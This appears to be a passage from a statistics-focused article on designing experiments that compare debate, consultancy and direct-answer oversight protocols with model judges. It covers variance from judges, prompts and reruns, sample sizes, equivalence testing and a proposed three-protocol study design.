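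Experiments with people are the most expensive, partly because different people usually judge each protocol. Carro and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed at least 200 people, 20 for each combination of five protocols and two kinds of prior belief. They assumed a conventional "medium" effect, which for right-or-wrong answers near 50% accuracy means effects that vary across the ten groups with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. With 40 people per protocol, a comparison of final accuracy between two protocols could reliably detect only gaps of about 31 points or more. Debate and consultancy ended up with 92 and 80 people, which lowers that minimum to 21 points. Detecting a 10-point gap would take about 390 people per protocol.

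### Why more questions are not enough

With one judge and one prompt, even a million questions would show only how much debate helps that judge with that prompt.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, splits the variance of a score into parts for each source. The same approach works for a gap. With n questions, J judges, P prompts and R runs of each combination, the variance of the average gap is

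σ_q²/n + σ_j²/J + σ_p²/P + σ_qj²/(nJ) + σ_qp²/(nP) + σ_jp²/(JP) + σ_r²/(nJPR).

Each σ² measures how much the gap varies. A judge who is equally lenient under both protocols adds nothing to σ_j², but one who gains unusually much from debate increases it. Terms with two subscript letters cover combinations, such as a prompt that helps debate with one judge but not another.

| Source of variation in the gap | More questions | More judges | More prompts | More reruns |
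|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | shrinks | – | – | – |
| Judges | – | shrinks | – | – |
| Prompts | – | – | shrinks | – |
| Questions with judges | shrinks | shrinks | – | – |
| Questions with prompts | shrinks | – | shrinks | – |
| Judges with prompts | – | shrinks | shrinks | – |
| Reruns | shrinks | shrinks | shrinks | shrinks |

An example with assumed values shows how much this matters. The true gap has a standard deviation of 5 points across judges and 3 points across prompts. The variance per question is 0.25, of which 0.10 is common to all judges and prompts and 0.15 is independent noise in each verdict. The last column shows how often a 95% interval that accounts only for questions and reruns would contain the average gap over all judges and prompts.

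| Questions | Judges | Prompts | Verdicts per protocol | Standard error from questions and reruns (points) | Full standard error (points) | Actual coverage of the "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | 1 | 128 | 4.4 | 7.3 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 | 6.0 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 5.9 | 13% |
| 200 | 5 | 3 | 3,000 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 3 | 15,000 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 50% |

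The larger single-judge study is more misleading than the smaller one because it has a narrower interval around the wrong value. Using 200 questions with five judges and three prompts gives a much better estimate than using 10,000 questions with one judge and one prompt, and requires fewer than a third as many verdicts.

### Measured variance in scores from model judges

Messing found the same loss of coverage in real data. Three models judged 4,676 pairs of chatbot answers, using five prompts each. Intervals based on a single judge and prompt covered the average over all 15 judge-prompt combinations reasonably well with 100 pairs of answers, but contained it only 78% of the time with 2,000 pairs.

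In one test, three judges rated the safety of 141 chatbot answers. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score. Interactions between judge and answer and between judge and prompt added another 29%, while prompt wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%. Across this test and one on political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones. Messing estimates that using three judges and three prompts would halve the standard error of the safety score at nine times the cost. Increasing to five prompts and eight reruns would cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduce the standard error by only another 5%.

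These percentages apply to scores. A gap between protocols may behave differently because a judge's general leniency cancels out. Messing's analysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents, is more relevant to reversals. Some models did relatively better in one harness, the software that supplies an agent's instructions and tools, than in another. This variation had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The published intervals separated 4 of the 16 neighboring pairs of models on the leaderboard, but Messing could separate none after accounting for the harness.

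*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) focuses on comparisons between systems. Nine judge models scored answers from 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each) on a scale of 0 to 5. Each judge scored every answer three times, for about 350,000 judgments. The questions came from three well-known tests and a fourth set that Anand built to distinguish the systems.

With one judge and 30 questions, two systems had to differ by 0.58 to 1.24 points, depending on the test, to be significantly different. Even with unlimited questions, they would have to differ by 0.40 to 1.09 points, because judges disagree about which systems are better. The median improvement in 60 published comparisons was only 0.28 points. Anand calls the thresholds minimum detectable differences but sets them at 1.96 standard errors, so a true difference of that size would be significant only about half the time. To be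 significant 80% of the time, the true difference would have to be 2.80 standard errors, which is 1.4 times as large.

Anand also measures reliability, the share of the variation in average scores that reflects real differences between systems. On the MT-Bench test, a single judge from the full panel could reach a reliability of at most 0.60, however many questions the test included. This maximum rose to 0.80 when Anand left out a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate. Claims about judges in general therefore depend on which judges the panel includes.

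When four judges compared two answers instead of scoring one, the ceiling rose to 0.986, high enough to impose almost no limit. This result comes from only 11 systems, but even the lower end of its interval, 0.934, is above every ceiling for single scores. The comparisons also introduced an order bias, since a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Debates over two answers resemble these comparisons, while a verdict on one proposed solution is closer to single scoring. Judge disagreement could therefore matter more for verdicts on one solution, the format Elasky and colleagues used, though nobody has tested this for oversight protocols.

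### Verdicts that change between identical runs

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judge models ten times each on the same answers at temperature zero, which should make a model's output repeatable. The chance that two runs gave different verdicts ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one test. It was about 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of Gemini's verdicts never changed, but on one test 12.5% changed at least once in ten runs.

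These rates can be used directly in the sample-size formula. If a verdict is right with probability p, two runs differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of one run. The gap between two protocols on a question includes one verdict from each, so judge reruns add a variance equal to the flip rate. If judges of debates were as unstable as Gemini, reruns would account for 0.05 of an assumed discordance rate of 0.25, or a fifth. At Sonnet's highest rate, they would account for about two fifths. Generating a new debate for each run would add more noise. Ayyagari's experiment doesn't measure that noise because the answers under judgment never changed.

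Changes in individual verdicts between runs mostly averaged out over a whole test. Gemini, as judge, picked the same top one, top three and top five models in every run, but Sonnet 4.5's top three changed in at least half of the comparisons between runs. Question sampling made the rankings more uncertain than rerunning the judge did. On a 500-question test judged by Gemini, question sampling alone left six of the nine pairs of neighboring models in the ranking unresolved, judge reruns alone left three, and the two together left six.

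Changing the judge had a larger effect. Ayyagari listed 15 expected rankings, such as a newer model beating an older one. Gemini reproduced 12 of them in all ten runs, but only 8 held in every run with every judge. A length limit cut off some answers, which may have exaggerated the disagreement.

Ayyagari recommends at least five reruns and judges from at least two model families. Anand finds that a single run is always the best use of a fixed budget. On MT-Bench, the best split of 120 judgments is 30 questions with four judges, and the best split of 1,080 is 108 questions with ten judges.

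The two recommendations serve different purposes. Reruns are necessary to measure how unstable a judge is, but they are an inefficient way to reduce error. If half of the variance per question came from differences between reruns, running each question three times would cut the number of questions needed to detect a 5-point gap from 780 to about 520, but double the total number of runs. This is worthwhile only when good questions are scarce, as they often are in oversight research. In Miller's example with 198 questions, ten runs under each protocol cut the minimum detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

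Reruns also have to generate new responses. When Anand first repeated the judgments, the service returned a stored copy of the earlier response 99.8% of the time, which made every judge look perfectly consistent.

### Five pairings treated as a sample

In the five pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, debate's leads over consultancy (14.0, 14.0, 15.7, 1.4 and −0.2 macro-F1 points) average 9.0.

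The only uncertainty in how much debate helped on average in these five pairings comes from the problems and puzzles. The published intervals imply a standard error of 1.4 points for that average, and an interval from about 6 to 12 points.

A developer with a different pair of models needs to treat the five pairings as a sample. The gaps have a standard deviation of 7.7 points, so the standard error of their mean is 7.7/√5 = 3.4. With only five observations, the 95% confidence interval uses a multiplier of 2.78 instead of 1.96 and runs from −0.6 to 18.5 points. The mean gap is therefore not significant (p = 0.06), even though three of the five gaps are individually significant.

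More questions would hardly narrow the interval for the average gap, because sampling error explains only about a sixth of the variance between the five gaps. With unlimited questions, the interval would shrink from ±9.6 to about ±8.7 points. If the spread stayed the same, eight pairings would be enough to detect an average lead of 9 points 80% of the time, and an average lead of 5 points would take about 21. The range for a single new pairing is much wider, from about −14 to +32 points. That range is unreliable because it assumes a normal distribution and rests on only five gaps, which fall into two clumps.

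Whether the interval for the mean includes zero depends on small decisions about the sample:

| Gaps included | Mean (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All five, original prompts | 9.0 | −0.6 to 18.5 |
| Simpler judge prompt in the two pairings that tried it | 7.0 | −2.8 to 16.9 |
| Code and mathematics results averaged for each pair of models | 10.0 | 1.7 to 18.3 |
| Without the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B | 11.3 | 0.7 to 21.8 |

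Treating the pairings as a sample is fair when someone claims that debate helps weak judges in general. It would be fairer if the pairings were drawn at random from those that developers might use, but Elasky and colleagues chose the models. Qwen3.5-35B appears twice, once as a judge and once as the stronger model, and the two logic pairings differ from the other three in both task and developer.

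The average gain of 9.0 points is a less fair summary if the split between pairings has a known cause. Elasky and colleagues argue that the cause is the critic's advantage over the judge. If they are right, the average combines two kinds of pairing and describes neither, and a developer should measure the critic and the judge before deciding. The three successful pairings alone average 14.6 points. But Elasky and colleagues arrived at this explanation after seeing which pairings gained, so using it to exclude the other two would make debate look more reliable than the evidence supports.

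Researchers could settle this with new pairings. They would measure each critic and judge and write down which pairings should gain before running the debates. With eight independent pairings, four of them predicted to gain, those four would show the four largest gaps by chance only once in 70 times.

### Showing that two protocols are about equally good

A non-significant gap doesn't show that two protocols are equally good. Showing that requires an equivalence test, which assumes the protocols differ meaningfully unless the data show otherwise. Researchers choose a margin within which a gap wouldn't matter, and claim equivalence only if the 90% interval for the gap lies entirely inside it. They use a 90% interval because the procedure combines two tests, one against each end of the margin, each at the 5% level.

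Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, reports the smallest equivalence margin that each result could support, which is the distance from zero to the farther end of its 90% interval. For gpt-oss, the interval for debate's lead runs from about −0.5 to +3.3 macro-F1 points, which supports equivalence within ±3.3 points. The smaller Qwen pair supports ±2.9. With a margin of 5 points, both results would count as evidence that debate and consultancy are about equally good for those models.

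A null result from a small study supports a much weaker conclusion. At a discordance rate of 0.25, the non-significant difference between debate and direct answering on Kenton and colleagues' image task rules out only gaps larger than about 14 points in either direction.

If the true gap is zero, showing equivalence within ±5 points takes about 860 questions at the same discordance rate, and showing it within ±3 points takes about 2,380. If the true gap is 1 point, showing equivalence within ±5 points takes about 1,000 questions. Researchers should choose the margin before seeing the results, since almost any result is equivalent within some margin. Kaplan used ±5 points as a reference but acknowledges not choosing it in advance.

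Kaplan also recommends a null test, in which the same model answers every question twice and researchers analyze the two sets of answers as if they came from different models. In 40 such comparisons on one set of questions, the 95% interval excluded zero twice, as expected by chance. An oversight study could similarly run the debate protocol twice, and a significant gap between the two runs would usually point to a mistake in the analysis. Most of the noise in Kaplan's study came from the models under test, and only 2–16% came from the model that scored them. This differs from Messing's result mainly because Kaplan used the same scorer before and after each change, which cancelled out much of the scorer's bias.

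### A design for three protocols on four tasks

The calculations above suggest the following design for comparing direct answering, open consultancy and debate. It assumes questions with two possible answers and a discordance rate of 0.25.

| Feature | Choice |
|---|---|
| Questions | 1,400 per task, the same ones for all three protocols |
| Judges | Eight, from at least three developers |
| Stronger models | Two, from different developers, each arguing on half the questions |
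| Judge prompts | Three, each used on a third of the questions |
| Answer order | Two verdicts per judge, question and protocol, one in each order |
| Reruns | Everything twice on 200 questions, with stored responses turned off |
| Margin for equivalence | ±5 points, fixed in advance |

This comes to about 270,000 verdicts and 11,200 debates and consultancies, far fewer than the five million model calls that Kenton and colleagues made. The total is smaller because the design doesn't run every prompt on every question. All three protocols must still use the same prompt on any one question, or differences between prompts will affect the measured gap between protocols.

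A pilot on 200 questions should come first. If the discordance rate is 0.25, the pilot would measure it to within about ±0.06. The final number of questions should allow for the upper end of that range, which would mean about 1,700 per task. Questions that share a story or topic raise the number further, by another 20% if there are three questions per story and a correlation of 0.1 between them.

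The researchers should publish their list of tests before running the main experiment. Comparing three pairs of protocols on four tasks gives 12 comparisons. The researchers should average each one over the eight judges and apply a Holm correction across all 12. The 1,400 questions would be enough to detect a 5-point gap even with one verdict per question, and averaging over judges and orders should make the tests more sensitive. These tests support claims about the eight judges in the study.

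Claims about other judges need a separate test, which averages each judge's gap over tasks and treats the eight averages as eight observations. If true gaps vary between judges by about 7 points, as they seem to in the five pairings above, this test would detect an average lead of about 8 points. Adding questions would barely change that figure. Two stronger models are enough to show whether the gap depends heavily on which one argues, but too few to estimate how much it would vary across other stronger models.

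For reversals, the list should include two Gail–Simon tests, one across the four tasks and one across the eight judges, with a correction for running both. Combining the tasks gives each judge 5,600 questions, enough to detect a reversal in a single judge if its gap is about 2.6 points, before correcting for the two tests. The judges see the same questions, so the researchers should get the p-value by resampling whole questions, keeping all eight judges' verdicts on each question together, instead of using the standard critical values.

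With 1,400 questions, a test would establish equivalence within the ±5-point margin about 96% of the time if the true gap were zero, and 80% of the time if it were 1.7 points. The paper should then report each gap as showing a lead for one protocol, equivalence within the margin, or neither.

A team with a tenth of the budget should drop tasks and protocols before judges. Comparing only debate and open consultancy on one task requires no correction for multiple tests, so 780 questions are enough to detect a 5-point gap. Running both protocols with eight judges and both answer orders takes about 25,000 verdicts.
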